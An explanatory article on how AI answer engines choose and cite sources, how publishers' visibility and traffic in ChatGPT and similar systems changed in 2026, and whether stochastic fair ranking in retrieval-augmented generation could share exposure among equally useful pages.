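Even a link to the right publisher can harm that publisher if the answer is wrong. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites 2025 research by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union on the risk that readers will blame a publisher for the model's mistake.

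### Why a model prefers one document to another

When several documents could support the same sentence, the model may follow one and ignore the rest. The order of the documents explains part of this, but some documents influence the answer more than others even in the same position. In 2024, Wan and colleagues compared how relevance and style affect which evidence sways a model's answer, and found that a close match to the query had a large effect. They did not study the effect of who published the evidence.

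In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

Repetition could reverse this order. When the table from a social media user appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two social media users above a single copy of the table shifted the result by only 6 points, so the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. Copies can therefore affect the answer as well as the credit. If a prompt contains a wire story twice and a local paper's conflicting account once, the wire story has an advantage whether or not it is accurate.

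Models also favour some real outlets over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had twelve models choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 events. The articles came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles changed which articles the models chose, so some of what looks like a preference for liberal content may be a preference for certain publishers. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

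Some of these preferences are sensible, such as giving a medical journal more weight on medicine, as a careful reader would. In a separate test with matched papers, models chose the one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision.

A model's preference for a source does harm when it outweighs what the document says. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested this with twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and showed each one in every position. All twelve models favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

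They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model chose just one of the two. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a site the model avoided, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Better items from favoured sites may have had other advantages that the researchers didn't measure, so they also swapped the site names on pairs of equally suitable items. With every model, the same item did better under a favoured name, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products and 3 to 24 points for hotels.

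Song and colleagues found two likely causes: patterns in training data and missing information. After training on choices in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time, models picked that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally good. When a listing gave no price, models sometimes inferred that a favoured shop would be cheap, and adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested. A publisher that models tend to avoid may therefore benefit from stating facts that readers would otherwise have to guess. However, these experiments measured which items models selected, and their choice of links may not follow the same pattern.

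Labels can also change which sources a model cites even when they don't name a publisher. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues gave models ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. They labelled that document as written by a person and the other nine as written by AI, or the reverse. When a person had actually written the document with the answer, Llama 3 gave it an average of 59.9% of its citations under the true labels and 44.8% under the false ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 66.1% and 60.3%. The share of correct answers changed by less than 3 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

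Models may react more strongly than people do to labels that say whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people and 13 models judge which of two passages better matched a literary style. Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 14 percentage points and models' choices by 34.

### What better citation cannot repair

If an engine linked to every page that shaped its answer and only those pages, and always put the original ahead of its copies, it would help publishers whose pages the model uses without a link. It would not help those whose pages never reach the model. In the example of the four shoe makers, a Shapley calculation would divide all the credit between A and B, whose pages were in the prompt, and C and D would get nothing.

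The test for whether a page is needed also depends on the ranking. If a researcher removes A's page and leaves its place empty, the answer gets worse, so the page appears to be needed. If C's page moves up to fill the place, the answer may be just as good. In that case, A's page was needed only because the cutoff had excluded C's. If an operator paid publishers for their measured contribution, whether B or C got paid would depend on the hundredth of a point that put B ahead.

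Fuller records would at least show publishers at which stage their pages were dropped. Strauss and colleagues want companies to release a standard log for each answer, covering the search, the re-ranking and the citations, with a score for each page. If the log included pages ranked below the cutoff, the maker of shoe D could see that the engine had found its page and dropped it. To get the page into the answer, the operator would still have to change the ranking or let more pages through.

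## Which publishers appear in live AI search

The maker of shoe D can't read an answer engine's log, but it can ask the engine about running shoes and check whether its shoe appears in the answer. Researchers and marketing firms do this with thousands or millions of questions to measure visibility, which is how often and how prominently a provider appears in the answers users see.

### Why one screenshot proves little

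The same provider can appear in one answer and be missing from the next, depending on the engine, the date, the wording of the question and chance. Visibility is therefore an average over all of these:

visibility = Σ (share of requests with that engine, date and wording) × (share of repeated runs in which the provider appears)

Suppose shoe D appears in 60% of runs on one engine and 10% on another, and 20% of shoppers use the first engine while 80% use the second. Its overall visibility is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, or 20%. If the maker takes ten screenshots of randomly chosen shoppers' answers, there is an 11% chance that none of them shows the shoe. A marketing agency that takes ten and keeps the best one has an 89% chance of having a screenshot with the shoe in it to show its client. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) argues for repeated measurement.

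Rankings built from many answers also change without a notable event. *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026), from Searchable, a firm that tracks brands in AI answers, compared the brands ChatGPT cited most in two three-day periods in early August. Only 43% of the top five in the first period were still in the top five in the second.

A ranking also depends on whether it counts mentions of a name or links to a website. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’*, reports figures from Semrush, which sells visibility tools and sent 2.5 million British prompts a month to AI platforms. The supermarkets Tesco and Asda were among the 100 most-mentioned brands on every platform every month. But in July, Tesco's website was the 25th most cited by ChatGPT in Britain and Asda's was the 606th.

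Brand names and links to the brands' websites tend to appear together in AI answers. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, analysed 34,960 answers to questions that named no brand, collected by his own visibility firm. When neither a brand nor its website turned up in the recorded searches and sources, GPT mentioned the brand 2.8% of the time. When GPT cited the brand's website without having searched for the brand by name, it mentioned the brand 49% of the time. This doesn't show that the citation caused the mention, since a model that was already going to recommend a brand may look for its website.

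### Eighty questions, twenty times each

The study by Jiang and colleagues is the most detailed public record of how ChatGPT gets from a question to its citations. They took 80 questions that people had asked AI search systems, half in Chinese and half in English. The questions called for facts, summaries, analysis or recommendations. Between late March and late July 2026, the researchers put each question to ChatGPT 20 times on each of two main settings, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. The data ChatGPT sends to the browser showed them the search queries, the candidate pages returned and the references ChatGPT chose.

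| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Main candidate pages per answer | 18.7 | 23.5 |
| Cited pages per answer | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Different candidate pages over 20 runs | 96 | 132 |
| Candidates that appeared in only one run | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Candidates that appeared in at least 14 runs | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Cited pages that Google's results also contained | 9.4% | 6.4% |
| Cited websites that Google's results also contained | 26.1% | 22.8% |

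ChatGPT attaches supporting pages to some of its references. Jiang and colleagues count these pages as cited whenever ChatGPT selects the reference, even if the user never sees separate links to them. Users may therefore see fewer links than the table suggests.

Most of the variation between runs came from the candidate pages. Any two runs of the same question shared about 30% of their combined candidate pages and about 40% of the websites, so ChatGPT often returned to a site but picked a different page. A publisher that tracks a single article will see more variation than one that tracks its whole site.

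Pages that ChatGPT retrieved more often were also more likely to be cited. Jiang and colleagues held out one of 20 runs, counted how often each of its candidate pages appeared in the other 19, and used that count to predict which ones ChatGPT would cite in the held-out run. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cited page scores higher than a randomly chosen uncited one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC for pages was 0.619 for GPT-5.3 and 0.651 for GPT-5.5. Predictions were somewhat more accurate for whole websites, at 0.666 and 0.709.

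A page's position in the search results only weakly predicted whether the model cited it, with an AUC of 0.561 for GPT-5.3 and 0.623 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.3 still cited 24% of the pages ranked below 15th, and GPT-5.5 cited 19%. For these answers, which had room for several references, appearing in the results seems to have mattered more than exact rank.

The length of the extract the search returned predicted citation about as well as position did. About one in six cited extracts had at least 500 characters, compared with fewer than one in fifty uncited ones. A long extract may give the model more information to use, or the search system may return more text from pages it already rates highly.

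All of these findings are correlations. Jiang and colleagues changed no pages or rankings, so they can't say whether a page would gain citations if it came up more often. Answering the question well may cause a page both to come up often and to earn citations.

The small overlap with Google partly reflects how it was measured. Jiang and colleagues collected five pages of Google results for each question, about 43 links, and compared them with every page ChatGPT had cited in any of its 20 runs. A page cited once counted as much as one cited every time, which lowers the overlap. ChatGPT also searched with its own queries. On the Chinese questions, it searched only in English in 67% of the GPT-5.3 runs and 70% of the GPT-5.5 runs. But even OpenAI's developer interface, also queried 20 times per question, found fewer than a quarter of the pages ChatGPT cited. A publisher therefore can't work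 out its visibility in ChatGPT from its Google ranking, and testing through the developer interface is only a partial substitute for testing ChatGPT itself.

More searching produced more candidate pages but hardly more citations. GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged about 12 queries, 74 main candidates and only 7.8 cited pages per answer. The researchers could test it on only 30 questions before OpenAI withdrew it, and these were not the same set used for the faster settings, so the comparison is rough.

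Eighty questions are too few to represent what people ask ChatGPT, and the product keeps changing. ChatGPT switched to another model without notice partway through two sessions.

### How concentrated the citations are

Across many questions, a few websites collect a large share of the citations and most of the rest appear once or twice. This table combines the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos on politics, health and the environment with the figures in *Don't Measure Once*, which covered four consumer industries from January to March 2026:

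| Engine | Citations going to the top 25 sites | Sites cited at most twice | Gini, Allaham and Diakopoulos | Gini, *Don't Measure Once* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.9% | 82.8% | 0.648 | 0.684 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 72.5% | 0.595 | 0.723 |
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 88.4% | 0.563 | 0.671 |
| Copilot | 15.6% | 86.9% | 0.493 | – |
| Google AI Mode | – | – | – | 0.782 |

The engines' ranking by concentration depends on the measure. Perplexity gives the largest share to its top 25 sites, but its Gini coefficient is lower than ChatGPT's and Gemini's. Gini coefficients from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the questions asked and the length of the collection period.

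Comparisons within one study are safer. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.895 for Baidu's AI search in Chinese, compared with 0.500 for Google's in Chinese and 0.462 in English. The top website took 27.1% of the appearances on Baidu, compared with 6.6% on Google in Chinese and 5.5% in English. Both measures differed far more between the two engines than between the two languages on Google.

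Whether AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search depends on the measure. Users see fewer sources in a single AI answer. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) counted an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites in AI search, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites in ordinary search. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) ran 1,000 queries like "top 10 most reliable smartphones" and found little overlap between the sites that four AI systems cited and those in Google's top ten.

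Kai-Cheng Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that 20 news outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Citations from Google's and Perplexity's models were less concentrated. Yang found this consistent with earlier audits, which showed that ordinary search engines also favoured a small number of established outlets.

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared the concentration of AI citations among news sites with the concentration of those sites' traffic. They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration equal to the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market have an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000, and a monopoly has 10,000. In the median country, the HHI of citations was 1.23 times that of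 traffic for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT, 1.57 for Google's AI Overviews and 2.08 for Gemini. Grouping outlets by owner reduced the differences but did not remove them.

Part of this gap may come from the method. Carragher and Carley note that AI systems cite few sources by design, which may make some extra concentration unavoidable. A small sample also raises the HHI by chance. If an engine picked 50 citations at random from 100 equal outlets, the HHI would average about 298, although the true value is 100. This could matter for countries with few citations in the data. The citation counts came from Ahrefs, a marketing-data company whose questions are mostly in English and weighted toward the United States.

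Carragher and Carley also studied a smaller set of questions from real users, about 40% of them not in English. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

Carragher and Carley estimate that the concentration of news ownership in the United States would rise by 33.3% if all of Google's ordinary search traffic passed through AI Overviews and readers visited outlets in proportion to the citations. By comparison, they estimate a 9.9% increase from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. But readers may not follow the citations. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked American households on desktop computers and found that visits from ChatGPT were, taken together,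 spread more evenly across websites than visits from Google, with different households going to different specialist sites.

The subjects people read about may also become more varied. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared the sources cited in AI answers with the articles a control group read. The share covering the ten most popular news topics was 6.4 percentage points lower among the cited sources. Topics can become more varied even when citations are concentrated among a few publishers, because large outlets can cover many topics.

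### The shifts of 2026

Publishers' visibility in ChatGPT's answers changed abruptly several times during 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from marketing firms, which collect answers every day but sell services to companies worried about such changes.

Some swings affected all publishers because the engine changed how many links it gave. seoClarity, which tracked ChatGPT in five countries, recorded sharp drops in citations on March 8 and April 19 and a recovery toward the earlier level in May. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, monitored 82,000 Gemini responses and found that the share with any citation fell from 99% to 76% within two weeks in February and March, enough for a publisher to lose about a quarter of its links without any competitor overtaking it.

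Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within days in August, according to the tracking firm Promptwatch. Promptwatch warned that a fault in data collection could be responsible. Searchable recorded a similar fall at the same time, from 12.6% of answers to 1.7%, though its two data suppliers disagreed about the size.

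In Searchable's records, ChatGPT's searches that mentioned Reddit fell by only 25%, while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%. Searchable concludes that ChatGPT had lost access to Reddit rather than downgraded it. That fits the figures, but only OpenAI and Reddit could confirm it. Reddit told Axios that the drop had no meaningful effect on its business.

A broader change came on August 8. Searchable compared 266,182 identical prompts before and after that date, and the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. ChatGPT also began to aim many of its searches at particular websites. Searchable can't tell whether it was doing more research or only showing more of what it had always done. The links in the answers are better evidence because they don't depend on that list. This is how each group's share changed between the first week of August and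 August 9 to 13:

| Type of site | Change in share of pages listed as consulted | Change in share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| The tracked brands' own sites | −5% | +80% |
| Regulators and other institutions | +54% | +35% |
| Editorial sites | −36% | −60% |
| Review platforms | −27% | −69% |
| Forums | −19% | −79% |

Editorial sites' share of citations fell to 40% of its earlier level. Total citations grew 1.68-fold over the same days, so the number of links to these sites fell to 0.40 × 1.68, or about 67%, of what it had been. The list of consulted pages grew even faster than citations did, so the number of editorial pages on it rose by about 16%. If the list is accurate, ChatGPT linked to these sites less while consulting slightly more of their pages.

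*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported a similar shift in October. Government health, research and regulatory sites had climbed in Ahrefs' American rankings, while explainer sites had fallen. Since two firms found this in separate data, the shift toward primary sources is probably real. But the biggest gain in Searchable's table went to companies' own websites, which are primary sources for a product's weight or price but poor sources on whether the product is any good. The prompts also came from brand tracking, so the figures describe commercial questions better than questions about news. In Semrush's data, news made up a larger share of citations on ChatGPT than on Gemini or Google's AI search tools in every month from January to July, before the change.

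In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that some major publishers had lost up to 90% of their ChatGPT citations while their Google rankings held. The 90% figure is the worst case, so it doesn't show how much a typical publisher lost. The stable Google rankings are also weak evidence about the cause, because so few of the pages ChatGPT cites appear in Google's results.

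Ahrefs' public list can't settle the matter. In *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026), one site lost 46% of its citations in a single month, another gained 62%, and nine of the 50 were new. Any listed site except Wikipedia, which leads with a 10.1% share, would drop off the list if it lost 90% of its citations, so the list wouldn't show the worst losses. Each site's share is also calculated only from citations of the 50 listed sites, which makes it look larger than it is.

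To show that a publisher fell in the ranking, a firm would need to run the same prompts repeatedly before and after the change, and record which pages ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite. Without a record of those uncited pages, a drop in the publisher's links could equally come from blocked access, fewer links per answer, or fewer searches. According to Southern, most of ChatGPT's answers to free users who weren't logged in involved no search, and those answers can't link to any page.

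### How many readers click

Most people who see a citation don't follow it. The Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and in 15% of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. Google called the method unrepresentative. Another problem is that summaries may appear mainly for questions that need no further reading.

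Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided that problem with a randomised experiment. About 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some, it hid the AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up, and for others it changed nothing. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when it was hidden. The overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%. Agarwal and Sen later put the figure at 39.8% in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. Hiding the overviews didn't change how often people clicked on advertisements, how many searches they made or how satisfied they were with their searches.

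Chatbots send even fewer visitors. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months. The session and query rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain several questions and many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website. The data end in July 2025.

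Publishers' total traffic has fallen less than their search traffic, but the effect is uneven. Google Search referrals to publishers fell 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, according to Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of sites (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views at the end of 2025, even after ChatGPT's contribution had more than tripled in a year (Axios, 2026, *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*). Total page views fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025, according to Search Engine Land, because more readers came directly or through messages. Small publishers had less direct and message traffic to offset their search losses. Their search referrals fell 60%, compared with 22% for large publishers, according to Chartbeat figures reported in DesignRush's *Publisher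 Traffic Falls 33% Globally as AI Overviews Reshape Search*.

Some evidence is more encouraging for publishers. Seer Interactive's April announcement says the click rate on ordinary results beside AI Overviews rebounded 85% in early 2026, though from a low starting point. Google said in July that its AI features sent billions of clicks to websites every week, according to ICODA's *Google Says It Sends Billions of Clicks* (2026). That total can be correct even if each search produces fewer clicks than before.

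Visit counts can also be inaccurate. In October 2026, several analytics datasets showed a sharp fall in traffic from ChatGPT. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem*, reports that analysts traced the fall to links that opened without the tags identifying where a visitor came from.

### From a lower rank to a lower income

Publishers turn visits into money through advertising, subscriptions and data about their readers, as ProMarket sets out. For a site that lives on advertising, the income from one engine is a chain of multiplications:

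income = questions × chance of retrieval × chance of citation once retrieved × chance of a click × income per visit

Suppose people ask an engine 100,000 questions a month that a shoe-review site could help answer. The engine retrieves the site for 40% of them and cites it in a quarter of those answers, which makes 10,000 citations. If one reader in a hundred clicks the site's link, it gets 100 visits. That rate is generous, since Pew's 1% covers all the links in a summary. At two cents a visit, the site earns $2. If a new ranking halves the chance of retrieval, the income falls to $1.

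The same site could also lose money in ordinary search, even if its ranking didn't change. Digiday describes a lifestyle publisher whose article stayed on Google's first page for a popular query while the share of searchers who clicked fell from 5.1% to 0.6% within a year. At two cents a visit, revenue from 100,000 searches would fall from $102 to $12. A site like this loses far more money from the spread of AI answers than from a lower position within them.

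Reporting and testing cost a publisher the same when fewer people read the results, so one that spends 90 cents of every dollar it earns starts losing money once its income drops by more than 10%. A shoe maker, by contrast, still earns money when a shopper reads that its shoe is good and buys it in a shop without ever visiting the maker's website. The reviewer who judged the shoe earns nothing from that sale.

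One response is to pay publishers directly. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, charged AI companies for each crawl for about a year and then changed to paying publishers per citation. A crawl charge applies even if the page never appears in an answer, while a citation payment depends on every decision the engine makes up to the link. At a tenth of a cent per citation, the review site in the example would earn $10 a month, five times its advertising income from the engine, and the new ranking would cut that to $5.

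Paying publishers per citation would make them depend less on clicks and more on how the engine cites sources. When Gemini stopped giving links in about a quarter of its answers, publishers paid this way would have lost roughly that share of their income from it, regardless of how much their pages contributed to the answers. If an engine linked to a copy of an article, the payment would go to the copy's publisher. Paying by measured use could compensate publishers whose pages an answer relied on without linking to them, but copies could still reduce what the originals earned.

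## Whether fair ranking is owed to sources, and what it costs

When an engine passes over a useful page, the publisher loses readers and perhaps income. Whether that is unfair depends on what the operator owes its sources and whom it should treat fairly.

### Pages, providers, groups and users

Researchers distinguish several kinds of fairness. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) describes individual fairness in search as giving documents of similar relevance the same chance of a valuable position. Group fairness compares categories, such as pages about women and pages about men, and requires that a page's category not affect its ranking. Provider fairness adds up what each person or organisation receives across all its pages.

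User fairness concerns the people who ask the questions. Dehghan and McDonald define it in two ways: answers should be equally accurate for questions about every group, and retrieval should improve accuracy by the same amount for every group. A system can meet both conditions only if the model was equally accurate for every group without retrieval. In their tests, the gap between the best and worst groups in improvement from retrieval ranged from 1.4 to 36.7 points out of 100.

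These aims can conflict. In the earlier example, four shoe makers each have one equally useful page and the prompt has room for two, so equal treatment gives each page an exposure of 0.5. Maker A then publishes two near-copies of its page, making six useful pages. A, B and C are large companies and D is a small one. Only B's page mentions wide shoes, so runners with wide feet get a good answer only when the prompt includes it. The table shows each maker's total exposure under four targets. Where a target reserves one place for a single page, the other five pages share the second place equally.

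| Target | A (three pages) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: every page gets the same | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Provider: every maker gets the same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group: large and small makers get equal totals | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| User: runners with wide feet always get a good answer | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under individual fairness, A doubles its exposure by copying its own page. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, warn that fair-ranking systems can encourage such copying, and that near-copies may be hard to detect. Provider fairness usually removes the reward for copying, but it also has several versions. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) notes that some researchers want a provider's exposure to be proportional to the size of its catalogue, which would reward copying again.

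### The argument for random ranking

Kim and Diaz chose fairness to individual pages, partly because treating pages unfairly can lead to unfair payment of their providers. The case for bringing it into RAG has four steps:

1. Equally useful sources deserve equal exposure.
2. A fixed order denies it to some of them.
3. Stochastic ranking, which draws the order at random but favours pages with better scores, can supply it at little cost to the answers.
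4. RAG systems should therefore use stochastic ranking.

### Do equally useful sources deserve equal exposure?

An answer engine makes the same choice for everyone who asks, so two of four equally good pages can get all the benefit. A journalist, by contrast, can phone two of four equally good experts without wronging the others. Early exposure also tends to bring more exposure later. Patro and colleagues point out that clicks and sales can raise an item's estimated relevance, and that small providers may not survive if they are shut out at the start.

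The pages' scores are also only estimates. If A's page scores 0.82 and D's scores 0.79, the retriever may have them in the wrong order, and an operator that always picks A ignores that uncertainty. The operator may also never discover the mistake because, as *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) observes, a document that a system never retrieves generates no evidence that the system should retrieve it.

These are good reasons for an operator to vary its sources, but they don't show that it owes publishers anything. A better argument that it does is that answer engines use publishers' work and keep many of the readers who might otherwise visit their sites. *MaxShapley* mentions several lawsuits over lost traffic and revenue. But this argument supports a claim to payment at least as well as a claim to exposure, and an operator could pay the publishers it uses without changing its ranking.

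Joachims helped introduce fairness of exposure in 2018 but later criticised tying exposure to merit. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) argue that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to relevance rather than, for example, to relevance squared. They also show that proportional exposure can leave an item worse off than a random order would.

Their example has two users and two items, and each user sees only one item. The first user has a 0.8 chance of finding item 1 relevant and a 0.3 chance for item 2. For the second user, the chances are 0.5 and 0.4. The total relevance is 1.3 for item 1 and 0.7 for item 2. To match exposure to these totals, the system shows item 1 to the first user every time and to the second user 30% of the time. The second user sees item 2 the other 70% of the time. Item 2's benefit, measured as the expected number of users who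 see it and find it relevant, is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. A random order would give it 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.35.

| Ranking | Benefit to item 1 | Benefit to item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant item every time | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of the two benefits | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

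Saito and Joachims propose two tests instead. No item should benefit more from another item's positions than from its own, and no item should do worse than in a random order. Their method meets both tests, at least approximately, by maximising the product of the items' benefits, a rule from the theory of fair division. In the example, the rule shows item 1 to the first user and item 2 to the second, and both items do better than in a random order.

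The objection to proportional exposure concerns items of unequal merit, so it doesn't undermine the claim about equally useful sources. But it does affect how Kim and Diaz apply that claim. They count a page as useful if it improves the answer at all, so by their measure a page that improves it slightly deserves as much exposure as one that turns a wrong answer into a right one. That is also a choice about how to link merit to exposure, and it is no easier to justify than the others.

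Exposure may also bring a publisher little benefit. Patro and colleagues stress that timing matters for items such as breaking news and job applications. If a newspaper's turn in the prompt comes a week after the story broke, the newspaper gets its share of exposure but probably few readers.

### Does a fixed order deny it?

The question of fair ranking arises whenever there are more equally useful pages than places in the prompt. Live engines such as ChatGPT already vary their sources from run to run, but not to share exposure. They can still retrieve one page in most runs and an equally useful page in very few, if the second page matches fewer of the reworded queries.

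An operator could also share exposure without randomness, by rotating the pages in a fixed sequence or by keeping running totals, as Biega and colleagues do. Random ranking has the advantage of requiring no record of earlier answers.

### How Plackett–Luce sampling works

The usual way to draw a random ranking is Plackett–Luce sampling. Kim and Diaz add a setting called alpha (α), which controls how random the result is. Their procedure has six steps:

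1. The retriever scores every page as usual.
2. The system rescales the scores so that the lowest is 1 and the highest is 2.
3. It raises each rescaled score to the power α.
4. It turns each result into a weight by taking the exponential.
5. It draws the first page at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
6. It removes that page and draws the next from those that remain, until it has k pages.

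At each draw, the chance of picking a particular page is

chance = exp(rescaled score^α) / Σ exp(rescaled score^α)

where the sum covers only the pages still available.

Suppose the four shoe pages have their usual scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the two sock pages, E and F, score 0.42 and 0.32. The rescaled scores are 2, 1.98, 1.96, 1.94, 1.2 and 1. With α at 2, A's weight is exp(4), or 54.6, while D's is 43.1 and E's is 4.2. A has a 27% chance of ranking first, D has 21% and E has 2%. The table shows how often each page gets one of the two places in the prompt. The last column is the distance from the ideal, in which each shoe page has an exposure of 0.5 and each sock page has 0.

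| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A setting of 0 gives every page the same chance regardless of its score, while a setting of 8 effectively restores the old fixed order. The best setting here is 2, which shares exposure among the makers and nearly always leaves out the socks.

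The right value of α depends heavily on the size of the collection. With α at 1, the best page is only 2.7 times as likely as the worst to be drawn first. That is tolerable with six pages, but with a million the system would nearly always draw an irrelevant one. With α at 4, the best page is about 3.3 million times as likely as the worst to be drawn first. An operator searching the web would therefore need to set α high or shuffle only a shortlist.

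Sampling takes little time because adding a certain kind of random noise to each transformed score and sorting once gives the same probabilities as drawing the pages one by one. The system still writes only one answer per request.

### What random ranking did to the answers

Kim and Diaz tested this on LaMP, a set of seven tasks in which a model adapts its output to a person using documents from that person's history. In one task, the model writes a headline in the style of a journalist whose earlier articles it can retrieve. They built twelve systems by pairing three retrievers (BM25, SPLADE and Contriever) with four generators (three sizes of Flan-T5, and Flan-UL2). They left out questions with only one useful document, since there was no second useful document to share exposure with.

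For each question, they drew 100 rankings at each of four settings of α (1, 2, 4 and 8) and passed the top five documents from each to a deterministic generator. They grouped the results by disparity, rescaled so that a fixed order scores 1 and lower values mean more even exposure. They then compared each group's average answer quality with the quality under the fixed order.

They published detailed figures for two tasks, headlines and a classification task based on academic papers, and report similar trends for the other five. With twelve systems and two tasks, there are 24 comparisons at each level of disparity:

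| Disparity | Significantly worse | No significant difference | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (nearly random) | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly fixed) | 0 | 21 | 3 |

Nearly random ranking clearly lowered answer quality, measured on a scale where 1 is the best result a generator achieved in any run. For headlines written by Flan-UL2 with Contriever as the retriever, quality fell from 0.45 to 0.30. Milder randomisation usually made no detectable difference, and the largest significant gain was 0.11.

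Kim and Diaz write that every significant difference above a disparity of 0.2 was an improvement, but their table contains one exception. Headlines by the smallest Flan-T5 with Contriever lost 0.02 at a disparity between 0.2 and 0.4, a small loss that doesn't change the overall pattern. Chance alone would produce about five significant results across the 96 comparisons above 0.2, split between gains and losses. The table has ten significant gains and one loss, which suggests that some of the gains are real, although the comparisons share data and are not independent.

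Performance can fall even when a test finds "no significant difference." On the classification task, the smallest Flan-T5 with Contriever dropped by 0.29 from a starting score of 0.286, losing essentially everything, but the drop was not statistically significant. That model had only 51 usable questions, too few to detect even large effects reliably.

The groups may also contain different questions. With five places in the prompt, disparity cannot fall below 5 divided by the number of documents in the person's history, so someone with 25 documents or fewer cannot be in the lowest group, however random the ranking. Some of the differences between groups could come from the people in them rather than from the ranking.

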